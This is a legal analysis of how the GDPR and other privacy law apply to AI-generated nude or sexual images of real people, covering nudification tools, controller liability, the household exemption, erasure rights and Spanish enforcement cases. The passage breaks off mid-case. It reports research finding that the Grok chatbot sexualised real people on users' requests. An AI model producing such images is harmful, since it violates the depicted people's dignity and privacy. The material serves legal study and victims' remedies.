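# AI-Generated Intimate Images of Real People under the GDPR and Other Privacy Law: Coverage, Enforcement and Remedies

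## The images, the people involved and the kinds of law that apply

A synthetic intimate image is a realistic nude or sexual image of an identifiable real person, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). The person it shows, the depicted person, usually has not agreed to it and may not know it exists. The press often calls such images "deepfake pornography". Campaigners object to the phrase because "pornography" falsely implies consent (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*).

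Making or sharing these images is a crime in many countries, but prosecutors pursue the offender, and a conviction does not by itself take a picture off a website. Privacy law may offer another route, because the maker of the image has used information about a real person, normally a face, without that person's permission. European law gives people considerable control over information about themselves. It is a separate question whether that law covers a synthetic intimate image, and whether the depicted person can use it to obtain anything, such as removal or money.

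### How the images come about

AI-generated intimate images of real people go back at least to December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of nude pictures of famous women with face-swapping software. That software took skill to run, unlike most of the tools that have replaced it.

In the simplest case, the user uploads an ordinary photograph of a clothed person to a nudification tool, which may be an app, a website or a function of a chatbot. The software keeps the face and replaces the clothed body with an invented naked one. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that one photograph is enough and that the cheapest services charge six US cents an image. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) counts nearly 200 programs that let people with no technical skill do this within minutes. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that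 Ding and colleagues cite, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could wholly or partly undress a woman in a photograph. Together they had more than 705 million downloads, but that figure includes downloads for any purpose, so it does not measure the number of images or abusers. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

Another method is to adapt an image model, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions, to one person's face. Someone downloads a publicly available model and trains it further on photographs of that person until it reproduces the face on demand. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 such adapted models on public repositories, with about 15 million downloads. As few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes of training could produce one. It is hard to say how many served a sexual purpose.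 The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of them, but the site's rules forbade sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags off.

Those data end in December 2024. In 2025, the site that hosted most of the models banned any that imitated real people, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another repository. Cui and colleagues later examined an archive that supplied nearly all the sexual models circulating in one online community. The original hosts had deleted 63% of its models at least once, and all of those could still be downloaded.

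The user can also type a request that names someone. Because the user supplies no photograph, the model must already have learned the person's face from its training data, so this method works far better for famous people than for private individuals.

On the social network X, a user can reply to somebody's picture with an instruction to Grok, xAI's built-in chatbot, which posts the edited version in the same public thread. As Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) describe in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a maker once had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere, whereas on X a single reply does all of this.

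The same researchers examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image. They confirmed that in 1,526 of them (about 3%) Grok had sexualised a real person at a user's request. In 60% of those cases the user wanted more revealing clothes or more bare skin, and in 42% the user wanted clothes removed or nudity increased (one request could count under both). Much of the material therefore stops short of nudity, and some laws on "intimate" images may not cover a picture of someone in a transparent dress.

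### Who the images show

The people depicted are mostly women. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at some 2,000 adapted models and found that 96% imitated women, and Fontana and colleagues judged 80.9% of the people in their Grok sample to be "feminine-presenting".

The share who are private people is much less certain. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual images and videos from a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan between January and March 2026, and classed 55.8% of them as showing people who were not celebrities. They compare this with 4.7% in earlier studies and call it a significant shift. But a main source for the earlier work was a site that allowed only celebrities, so the difference may reflect where the researchers looked as much as any change over time. The software Cui and colleagues used to tell celebrities from other people was also right only 88% of the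 time.

The estimate for X is 22.7% private individuals, but it is even less reliable, because the software's labels for people's public roles matched the human reviewers' agreed answer only 52% of the time, and the reviewers often disagreed before settling on that answer. Neither percentage is very reliable, but both studies show that many people ask for pictures of someone who is not famous when anyone can ask for a picture of anyone. Schools are one place where this happens. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report that counted nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected worldwide.

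A private person's face has little commercial value, which weakens her claim under legal rights built around commercial use. She may also never learn that an image of her exists, and so be unable to demand its removal. Cui and colleagues observed that images of non-celebrities rarely left the thread where they first appeared.

The fact that a picture is fake does little to reduce the harm. Ding and Suresh describe tools that stamp their output "AI-generated" or "FAKE" and argue that these images still damage the health, reputation and relationships of the people depicted. In one survey they cite, the public thought such videos were no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

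### The four parties

Besides the depicted person there is the user, who makes or shares the image. Two people can split this role. On the 4chan board, one person typically posted a photograph and a request, and another, who had the software and the know-how, made the image. A small number of users can account for a large share of cases. In Fontana and colleagues' sample of Grok images, nine of the 839 accounts produced a fifth of the cases.

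The operator runs the nudification tool and may be a well-known company or someone who deliberately stays anonymous. The platform hosts the resulting images and may be a social network, a forum or a classified advertising site. Grok is built into X, so the distinction between operator and platform is less clear in that case.

Other businesses support these. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies involved into eleven categories, including search engines, app stores and payment processors. They cite an audit of 85 nudification websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google sign-in worked on 53. Such suppliers have leverage. For example, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off.

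### Five kinds of law

Several bodies of law can apply to the same image. They differ in who has to act and what that person or authority can obtain.

| Kind of law | Who acts | Usually against | What can come of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | A data protection authority, or the depicted person | Whoever decides how to use the personal data | Erasure, a ban on the use, a fine, compensation |
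| Personality rights | The depicted person, in a civil court | The user, the operator or the platform | An injunction, damages |
| Criminal law | Police and prosecutors | The user | Punishment |
| Platform regulation | A public regulator | The platform | Removal of images, a fine |
| Rules on AI products | A public regulator | The operator or developer | The tool's withdrawal, a fine |

Data protection law governs the use of information about people. In February 2026, 61 privacy authorities signed the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions. In it, they remind organisations that AI image systems must comply with data protection and privacy rules, and call for accessible ways to request removal and rapid responses to those requests. The statement contains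 no legal reasoning on how the rules apply, and no US agency signed it.

Personality rights are civil-law rights over one's image, name, honour and private life. The closest US equivalent is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the use of one's name and likeness, mostly in commerce. To enforce either, the depicted person has to go to court herself and, at least at first, pay for it.

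Platform regulation includes two laws that don't depend on proving who made the image. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the EU's Digital Services Act in early 2026. The US Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove reported images within 48 hours.

Rules on AI products are the newest of the five kinds of law. The EU's AI Act applies to those who provide, deploy, import or distribute AI systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). An amendment of July 2026 prohibited nudification apps (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*) and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). American state laws mostly target individuals instead.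 Of the 63 state laws on these images that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target technology companies or their products. Minnesota passed another such law in May 2026, aimed at whoever controls a nudification service.

### The GDPR in outline

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. "Processing" covers almost anything done with the data. Data about someone's sex life belong to a special category, which nobody may process without an exception such as the person's explicit consent. It is not obvious whether an invented nude counts as special category data. An exemption for purely personal or household activity may also protect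 a user who never shares the picture.

Each EU country has at least one independent data protection authority to enforce the GDPR. When a company operates across borders, the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can proceed against it on its own territory, but there may be no office to send the decision to.

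The lead-authority system is slow. *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, mentions criticism of the system's delays and of procedures that vary from country to country. A new EU regulation limits ordinary cross-border investigations to 15 months and those under a simpler procedure to 12, as eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* reports. The most complex cases can take up to 12 months longer, according to the German technology news site heise. The limits apply only to cases that begin after 2 April 2027.

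Under Article 58, an authority that finds an infringement can issue a reprimand, which is a formal finding that carries no fine. It can also order the controller to erase data or change its practices, and it can ban the processing temporarily or permanently. It can impose a fine in addition to these measures or instead of them, but none of the money goes to the depicted person. For breaches of the basic principles, the special-category rules or people's individual rights, the maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is half that for breaches of some other duties, including the duty to build data protection into a product's design.

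She can act herself in three ways. The most direct is to ask the controller to erase the image under Article 17. The controller must act "without undue delay" and report what it has done within one month, or up to three months in complicated cases. Strangers can keep copying the image during that time. If the controller has made the image public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies that she wants them erased. It can refuse her request on several grounds, including that it needs the data to exercise freedom of expression.

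She can also complain, free of charge, to a data protection authority in the country where she lives or works or where the infringement took place. If she hears nothing about the complaint within three months, she can take the authority to court.

Article 82 gives her a right to compensation for material and non-material damage, so distress can count as well as lost earnings, but she has to sue to get it. She can bring the case in the courts of her own country. Where several controllers share responsibility for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. A non-profit organisation can make the complaint or bring the lawsuit for her, although it can claim compensation on her behalf only where national law allows. Any of these routes can fail if the operator is anonymous, because she may have no one to send the request to or to sue.

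## How the GDPR applies to a synthetic sexual image

All of those routes depend on the GDPR covering the image. The EU adopted the regulation in 2016, before face-swapped nudes spread on Reddit, so lawyers must ask whether a partly invented picture fits each of its general definitions. On the whole it does. The main doubts are whether the regulation applies to a user who keeps the picture to himself or shows it to a few friends, and whether a fake nude counts as data about someone's sex life.

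### Whether a false image is personal data

The obvious objection to treating a fake nude as personal data under Article 4(1) is that it contains no information about the person depicted, because software invented the body and viewers learn nothing true about her.

That objection is unlikely to succeed, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on EU law, reads the definition broadly. The 2017 case *Nowak* (C-434/16) concerned a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an examination and wanted to see his script. The CJEU held that "any information" in the definition includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The examiner's comments were therefore the candidate's personal data, and even a mistaken comment can be about him. Any one of the three links is enough, and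 a fake nude has all of them. It contains the depicted person's face, the user made it to see or show her naked, and it can change how other people treat her.

The accuracy principle also suggests that false information can be personal data. Article 5(1)(d) obliges controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct personal data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for, which would make little sense if personal data had to be true. According to PANELFIT's *Personal data*, part of the guidelines from an EU-funded research project, information does not have to be true or proven to qualify. An operator could argue that a picture stamped "FAKE" is not inaccurate because it doesn't pretend to be true. That might defeat a complaint about accuracy, but the picture would still relate to the person depicted.

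In January 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidance on AI images, *El uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Under this guidance, an image of an identifiable person is personal data whether it is a real photograph or one that AI has generated or altered. The person need not be named. It is enough that people in the setting where the image circulates can recognise her by her face, body, clothes, tattoos, surroundings or relationships. A cropped image that would not identify her to a stranger may therefore still be personal data in a school where classmates recognise the bedroom in the background. The guidance does not bind courts, but a court seems unlikely to depart from it on this point.

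Some AI-generated images of people fall outside the definition of personal data. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 July 2025* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the Latvian authority presumed that pictures made from generic text such as "children playing" involve no personal data, because they refer to no specific real person. The authority was considering illustrations, for example for charity appeals. Both the digest and Privacy Daily's *Latvian DPA* (2025) record an exception for an image that someone bases on a particular person and that others later associate with an identifiable individual.

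Most synthetic intimate images clearly fall within that exception, since the user wants to see a particular person. Accidental likenesses are harder to classify. Suppose a model generates an image of a fictional naked woman who happens to resemble a real one, and a stranger posts it under the real woman's name. The post is surely about her, but the person who requested the image may never have processed any of her data.

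The GDPR covers only living people, but the AEPD notes that a dead person's relatives may still have claims under related rights, such as those protecting honour and family memory.

### Who the controller is at each step

The AEPD considers uploading a person's picture, forwarding it, transforming it and generating new content from it to be processing, however trivial the purpose. Each of these acts needs a controller, and Article 4(7) allows several people to share the role.

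A user who uploads a photograph easily fits the definition of a controller, because he decides to make a nude of the woman in it and chooses the tool. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted on that basis in December 2025 when it issued a formal public warning to people and companies that use content-generation services, Garante Privacy's *Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2026). It told them that uploading a third party's voice or image could bring penalties.

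The operator of a nudification tool has a weak claim to be a mere processor, meaning a business that handles data on someone else's instructions and has lighter duties. The operator designed the service to undress people, and it decides how the system handles each file. The AEPD observes that providers of AI tools also commonly use uploads for their own purposes, such as checking quality or improving the service. Article 28(10) treats a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing as a controller.

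The CJEU's general test leads to the same result. In December 2025, the court decided *X mod Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (*Russmedia*), a case about an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It repeated that anyone who influences the processing for their own purposes, and so helps to determine its purposes and means, may be a controller. Joint controllers don't have to decide together, because separate decisions that complement each other are enough. They don't all need access to the data, and one may bear more responsibility than another.

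If the user instead downloads a model and runs it on his own computer, no operator receives the photograph, and the developer who published the model does not process it. Recital 78, in the GDPR's preamble, says only that software producers should be encouraged to consider data protection when they design their products. The user is therefore the only controller for generating the image.

Someone who trains a model on one woman's face processes her photographs to do it. The European Data Protection Board took the view in December 2024 that a model tuned to mimic one individual's voice contains personal data. The same presumably holds for faces. If so, a website that hosts such a model is processing the woman's data even before anyone makes a picture with it.

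Publishing such an image is also processing. A platform becomes a controller for that publication if it exploits the content for its own purposes, as the CJEU found Russmedia's marketplace did.

### Looking for a lawful basis

Every controller needs one of the six grounds in Article 6(1), and only consent or legitimate interests could cover undressing someone in a photograph. Legal obligation, vital interests and public task are irrelevant to it. Contract doesn't apply because the depicted person would have to be a party to it, and the user's agreement with the app doesn't involve her.

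Consent must be a free, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the depicted person's own wishes (Article 4(11)), and the controller must be able to prove it (Article 7(1)). A woman who posts a beach photograph has agreed, at most, to people looking at it. The AEPD says that a picture's presence on a social network or in a messaging group is not a general authorisation to load it into AI tools. Having the user tick a box to promise that the depicted person agreed doesn't help the operator much, because the consent has to come from that person.

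A controller can rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) only if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the depicted person's interests and rights do not override it, "in particular" if she is a child. In 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the CJEU accepted that a purely commercial interest can qualify, but only if it isn't contrary to law. The user therefore can't rely on this basis where making or sharing the image is a crime. Elsewhere, the balance still seems hopeless for the user. In the AEPD's view, a use needs a stronger justification the further it strays from a photograph's original context and the less control the person has over it, and it is difficult to think of a use further from that context than a synthetic sexual image.

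A platform that keeps a digital fingerprint of a reported image to block new uploads may also be processing the depicted person's data. It could properly rely on legitimate interests as its legal ground for doing so.

Even if a controller has a lawful basis, Article 14 requires it to tell people when it obtains their personal data from another source and what it is doing with the data, normally within a month. A user who secretly makes a nude image of a colleague is not going to tell her. The Garante's warning rests on both the lack of a lawful basis and the failure to notify the person depicted.

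### Sex life and biometric data

Whether a fake nude counts as data "concerning a natural person's sex life" under Article 9(1) is the most contested point of classification.

The argument against treating a synthetic nude as data concerning someone's sex life is that the naked body belongs to no real person, so it reveals nothing about anyone's sex life. Even a genuine nude shows what someone looks like undressed, which isn't obviously information about her sexual activity or partners.

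The case in favour relies on the CJEU's broad reading of Article 9. In C-184/20 (2022), Lithuanian anti-corruption rules required an official to declare his private interests, and part of the declaration, including his partner's name, would appear online. The declaration did not state his sexual orientation, but the Court held that Article 9 applied because readers could infer it from the partner's name. *Russmedia* went further, as the Court said that information about a person's sex life is still sensitive data when it is false and harmful. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex, argues in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025) that intimate images posted without consent "clearly constitute sensitive personal data".

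That is probably right for most of these images, but neither judgment fully settles it. The photographs in *Russmedia* were real, and nobody has suggested they were intimate. The data were sensitive because the advertisement claimed that the woman sold sex. A realistic fake of a woman having sex conveys a comparable claim about her. A fake that only removes her clothes conveys less, and one with "AI-generated" printed across it arguably conveys no claim at all. The transparent dresses and bikinis that users ask Grok for are even further from the claim in *Russmedia*.

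The data protection authorities have given little guidance on whether these images count as data about sex life under Article 9. The Garante lists Article 9 among the provisions that users of these tools are likely to breach, but its reasoning deals with biometric data and voices and doesn't mention sex life. The AEPD calls added nudity a sign of very high risk but doesn't invoke Article 9.

Whether the image counts as sensitive data matters little for a user without consent, who has already failed under Article 6, but it matters far more for platforms. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9(2), so a platform holding sensitive data cannot argue that its own interests outweigh those of the woman depicted. The duties that the Court imposed on Russmedia also depend on the data being sensitive. According to *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a summary by the EU's fundamental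 rights agency (FRA), the marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and refuse them unless the advertiser is the person concerned, can show her explicit consent or can rely on another exception. The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" herself does not help the platform, because the photograph she made public showed her clothed.

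Biometric data are another special category, but not every picture of a face qualifies. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as data resulting from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms unique identification, and Article 9 covers them only when they are processed to identify someone uniquely. The Garante applies the same test in its warning. A border gate meets this test when it converts a traveller's face into a numerical template and compares it with a passport. A nudification tool finds the edges of a face and body so that it can paint around them, which does not require identifying the person.

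Tools that keep one person's face consistent across many pictures come closer to processing biometric data covered by Article 9. They analyse and reuse the traits that make her recognisable, which the AEPD describes as a risk of persistent identification. The result arguably allows unique identification, as Article 4(14) requires. But the purpose is to reproduce her likeness, not to identify her, so Article 9 probably doesn't apply on this ground. It is more likely to apply when someone runs a stranger's photograph through a face-search engine to discover her name, because the purpose is then identification.

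### The household exemption

Many users never publish the images they make, and the GDPR may not apply to them. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), excludes processing by an individual in the course of a purely personal or household activity. In the preamble, *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* (gdpr-info.eu) gives correspondence and social networking as possible examples.

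Two CJEU judgments under the GDPR's predecessor mark the limits of the household exemption. In the first, Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, had built a non-commercial website at home with light-hearted notes about her fellow volunteers, one of whom had injured her foot. The Court held in 2003 that the exemption covers only activities within people's private or family life, which clearly do not include publishing data on the internet to an indefinite number of people.

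František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, fixed a camera under his roof after someone repeatedly broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. The recordings helped the police find two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. In 2014 the Court of Justice read the exemption for purely personal or household activity narrowly, emphasising the word "purely". It held that Ryneš could not rely on the exemption, whatever his reasons, because a camera that covers public space points outwards from the private setting of the person using it.

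A user who makes an image and keeps it on his phone is probably covered by the household exemption. *Lindqvist* does not apply, because he has published nothing. One could try to extend *Ryneš* by arguing that he reached outside his household when he used another person's photograph to make a sexual image. But the same reasoning would catch anyone who edits a holiday snap with strangers in it, and the AEPD accepts that many uses of AI on other people's pictures fall outside data protection law if they stay strictly personal. A stronger argument for applying the GDPR is that he sent the photograph to a company. The AEPD stresses that uploading is not a neutral act even if nobody ever sees the result, because the picture leaves the control of both the user and the person in it. No court has decided whether that is enough to take the user outside the exemption.

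Even if the household exemption covers the person who ordered the image, it does not cover the operator. Under Recital 18, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for personal or household processing. The company may therefore be liable for an image that stays private, even though the person who ordered it is not.

It is harder to say whether the exemption for "purely personal" activity covers sending the image to one friend. The preamble gives correspondence as an example of a personal activity, and one friend is not an indefinite number of people. But the AEPD limits the exemption to uses with no dissemination beyond the personal or domestic setting, and a friend who receives a file can pass it on in seconds. A court that took the word "purely" seriously could decide either way, though the sender seems to have a slightly stronger argument from the text.

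Whether the household exemption covers sharing an image with a group depends on the group. Under *Lindqvist*, it does not cover posting on a public forum or an open social media account. Nor does it cover anyone who makes these images for money, since it requires that there be no connection to a professional or commercial activity. According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Material Scope (Article 2 GDPR)*, any connection to the public also rules it out. A closed chat among four old friends looks like correspondence and a chat with sixty students looks much more like publication, but nobody has set a number at which the exemption stops applying. The AEPD describes the spread of a picture from one messaging group to another as a typical way of losing control of it. It has issued both a fine and a reprimand for sharing fake nudes, so it does not regard such sharing as purely domestic.

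Even where the exemption rules out the GDPR, criminal law and rights over one's image and honour still apply. The AEPD says that when there are clear signs of a crime, the matter belongs to the police, prosecutors and courts, not to the AEPD.

### Companies outside the EU

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR applies to any controller that processes personal data in the course of the activities of its establishment in the EU, regardless of where the servers are or where the depicted person lives. Under Article 3(2), it applies to a company with no EU establishment if the processing relates to offering goods or services, free or paid, to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough, but prices in euros or pages in Italian suggest that the company is seeking European customers.

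The wording fits nudification tools badly. It covers the data of people in the EU where the processing relates to offering services "to such data subjects", but a nudification tool offers its service to the user, not to the woman in the photograph. If "such data subjects" means the people whose data the company handles, she falls outside the rule unless the company also monitors her. If it means people in the EU in general, she is covered as long as the tool seeks European users. The broader meaning suits the regulation's purpose much better, and authorities appear to use it. The Garante has provisionally restricted data processing by a British Virgin Islands company that runs the undressing app Clothoff (Garante Privacy, 2026). In a note on the Spanish guidance, the law firm Alston & Bird likewise advises companies outside the EU that they must assess these risks if they offer services in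 Europe or target people there.

The GDPR has a gap in its coverage of individuals abroad. For example, it doesn't apply to someone in Brazil who reposts a fake nude of a Spanish woman, because that person is neither selling anything to Europeans nor, in the ordinary sense, monitoring them. It may still apply to the site that hosts the post.

### Journalism and satire

Article 85(2) requires EU countries to create exemptions for journalistic, academic, artistic and literary expression where these are necessary to reconcile data protection with free speech. A user or website may therefore claim that an image is a joke or a comment on the news.

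The CJEU narrowed the room for such claims in July 2026, in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB*. A man with an old conviction had sued a company that sold online access to Swedish criminal judgments. Swedish law exempted the database from the GDPR entirely and left him only defamation remedies. The Court held that countries can create such exemptions only for the four purposes in Article 85(2). It also defined journalism more tightly than before. The publisher must intend to inform the public and must edit the material or follow an editorial policy. It must also check factual claims and observe the profession's ethical rules. A website of invented nudes might have an editorial policy, but it meets none of the other conditions.

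The Court added that Article 85(2) allows no exemption from the GDPR chapter that contains the rights to complain to an authority, go to court and claim compensation. But a country may still exempt genuine art or journalism from the underlying duties, in which case the depicted person would keep these rights but have no breach to complain of. The judgment does not define "artistic" expression.

The Garante considered a satire defence in a case with no sexual content. The satirical television programme *Striscia la Notizia* took real footage of Enrico Mentana, news director at the channel La7, in his studio and used AI to dub him with lines he never spoke. The broadcaster, R.T.I., had paid La7 to license the footage and invoked the right to satire. It also pointed out that the EU AI Act's labelling duty for deepfakes would not apply until August 2026.

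According to PPC Land (2026), the Garante accepted in its decision of 23 July 2026 that satire is a form of free expression and needs no consent under Italian law, provided it respects the rights and dignity of the person concerned. It ruled against R.T.I. because the clips lacked the exaggeration that lets viewers recognise a fake, and the on-screen notices were not clear enough for an average or inattentive audience, particularly people who tuned in halfway. The Garante found breaches of Article 5 (lawfulness, fairness and transparency) and Article 25 (data protection by design). It banned further use of Mentana's data in this way and issued a reprimand, but imposed no fine because the legal question was new. The decision came almost 16 months after the Garante's first request for information.

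Two parts of the reasoning also apply to sexual images. First, the licence did not protect R.T.I., because Mentana was not a party to it. By the same logic, a user who bought or lawfully downloaded a photograph gains no right to make a fake nude of the person in it. Second, the Garante requires even satirical deepfakes to respect the person's dignity, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data Protection Authority* reports, and a fake nude is unlikely to do so. But the breaches the Garante found concerned deception. A crude sexual caricature of a minister that was plainly labelled and fooled nobody would raise only the question of dignity, which the Mentana decision does not settle.

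### Erasure and its deadlines

If the processing is unlawful, Article 17(1)(d) entitles the depicted person to have the image erased without proving that it harmed her. Article 12(3) gives the controller a month to tell her what it has done about her request, but the controller must not use that month to delay the erasure.

A controller that wants the two extra months for a complicated case must tell her why within the first month. If it refuses her request, it must explain why within the same month and tell her that she can complain to an authority or go to court (Article 12(4)). It cannot charge for any of this unless her requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive. If it has reasonable doubts about who she is, it may ask for more information to confirm her identity (Article 12(6)), which she may well hesitate to send to the operator of a nudification tool.

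The person depicted may want the image kept at first, because it is also her evidence. Article 18 lets her ask a controller that has used her data unlawfully to restrict that use instead of erasing the data. The controller then keeps the file but can do almost nothing else with it. In the Mentana case, the Garante similarly allowed R.T.I. to keep the clips for possible court proceedings.

Even prompt compliance may not achieve much. Russmedia took the false advertisement down within an hour of hearing from the woman, but other websites had already copied it. Article 17(2) requires the controller to pass her request on to others who hold copies, but this helps only if the controller can find them. The AEPD adds that the depicted person usually does not know which AI system the user chose or whom to ask, and cannot check whether a company has deleted its copy.

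### One photograph, from upload to repost

Suppose Anna and Tom are students on the same course in an EU country. Both are adults, so the example doesn't involve the law on child sexual abuse material. Tom saves a picture of Anna from her public profile and uploads it to a nudification app. The app's operator is based outside the EU but advertises in the students' language.

The operator is a controller from the moment it receives the file. It has no consent from Anna and no other ground under Article 6, so it is in breach even if no one else ever sees the result. It is likely but not certain that "such data subjects" in Article 3(2) includes her, and that the nude is also special category data, though the second point would not change the outcome for the operator. Tom is probably exempt at this stage. If a court decided that sending her photograph to a commercial service was not a purely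 personal act, he would also be a controller in breach.

Tom sends the picture to his friend Ben in a private message. This may still count as correspondence and so be exempt, but the law gives less guidance on this step than on any other. If the exemption does not apply, Tom is liable for the disclosure.

Ben posts the image to a chat group of sixty students from the course. He decided on his own to show it to them, so he is the controller of that act. The group is very probably too large for the household exemption, and if so, he has clearly breached the GDPR. Tom is not responsible for Ben's post merely because he supplied the file, but he would be if they had planned it together. The students who only look at the image have most likely done nothing that the GDPR covers.

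One of them reposts it on a public website that carries advertising and allows anonymous accounts. Under *Lindqvist*, that student cannot rely on the household exemption. The website may be a joint controller if it exploits users' posts for its own commercial purposes, as Russmedia did. The Court relied on several features of Russmedia's service, however, and Woods points out that it is unclear how many of them another service must share. If the website is a controller and the image is sensitive data, the website may have had a duty to stop the post before it appeared.

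Anna learns of the picture from a friend in the group. If she can find out who they are, she can demand erasure from the website, Ben, the student who reposted it and the operator. Each has a month to respond. She can also complain to her national authority or sue for compensation under Article 82. Tom, who started it, still has the original on his phone. If he is exempt, she can't use the GDPR to make him delete it and would have to rely on criminal law or her rights over her own image.

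## Spain: a fine and a reprimand for sharing fake nudes

Spain's AEPD has at least twice held that a person broke the GDPR by sharing a fake nude. It fined one 2,000 euros and reprimanded the other, a boy who was 13 when he sent the picture. Neither contested the case, so the AEPD did not have to decide whether the household exemption covers messages between schoolchildren, which would have been their best defence.

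### Almendralejo and the juvenile court

In August or September 2023, boys in Almendralejo, a town of about 30,000 people in south-western Spain, made fake nudes of 20 local girls aged 11 to 15. Sánchez Benítez (2025) describes the case in detail in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?*, drawing on the juvenile court's judgment. The boys took photographs from the girls' social media profiles and used at least two tools they had found through Telegram links, including ClothOff's website. They shared the results in two WhatsApp groups. According to The Irish Times, some of the pictures were also on pornographic sites by the time the parents found out.

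On 20 June 2024, the juvenile court in Badajoz held 15 boys responsible for 20 offences of degrading treatment and 20 of distributing child pornography, which in Spanish law includes realistic fakes. The judgment was agreed, so there was no contested trial. Each boy received a year of supervised liberty, with classes on sex and relationships, equality and the responsible use of technology. The court wiped the boys' phones before returning them, which removed their own copies but not copies elsewhere.

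The judgment awards no compensation to the girls. Sánchez Benítez finds this surprising and does not know whether the families gave up their claims or kept them for a separate civil case.

He also argues that the Spanish offences against privacy do not fit these images, because a fake exposes nothing truly private. Data protection law, by contrast, covers false images too.

### The fine

The AEPD began investigating in September 2023, after the first press reports. Particle.news' *Spain Issues First EU Fine for AI-Generated Fake Nude Under GDPR* dates the start of the investigation to 20 September and one victim's complaint to 2 October. *The AEPD sanctions the creation of sexual deepfakes generated with AI* (Viaplana, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells compliance software, adds that the AEPD asked prosecutors for help because minors might be involved. The AEPD also asked the tax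 agency to confirm the suspect's identity and address.

The AEPD announced the fine on 6 November 2025, more than two years after the case began, though Sánchez Benítez says the fine was already known in September. The agency reduced it from 2,000 euros to 1,200 because the offender admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. Reuters reported that Spanish media called it the first fine in Europe for this kind of content (Calero, *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors*).

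The published decision, file EXP202503445, is heavily redacted and omits the offender's identity and age. Sánchez Benítez identifies him as one of the 15 boys. The law firm ECIJA reaches a similar view in *Misuse of deepfakes in Spain* (2025), because the AEPD's text mentions the offender's parents as his legal representatives and refers to the extra protection that the law gives to minors. Several of the Spanish headlines collected in the OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025) say that the parents were the ones fined.

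The redactions also make it hard to tell what he did. The Irish Times says he created the images, and Reuters reports that he used the girls' faces and then distributed the result. But the AEPD said it punished him for disseminating the images, so the fine is a much better precedent against sharing a fake nude than against making one and keeping it.

The AEPD reasoned, as quoted by Sánchez Benítez, that a person's image is personal data, and that joining real faces to naked bodies that are not theirs and then spreading the pictures is processing. It found that none of the grounds in Article 6(1) applied, so the processing was unlawful. Viaplana says that the AEPD also ordered the offender to stop using the images and not to store or share anything similar in future, though the other accounts mention only the fine.

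### The reprimand

The other case is easier to follow because the AEPD removed names and numbers from its decision but left the dates and the reasoning. The AEPD's *Resolución de procedimiento de apercibimiento* (a decision in reprimand proceedings) on file EXP202506010 names no town and does not mention the Almendralejo events. The picture circulated in October 2023, some weeks after those events, and may be unrelated to them.

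On 18 October 2023, a friend sent a girl a screenshot to warn her that a boy was spreading a fake nude of her. The original photograph came from a story on her Instagram profile. Her mother complained to the AEPD the same day, attaching the screenshot and giving the boy's name and phone number. The AEPD accepted the complaint a week later.

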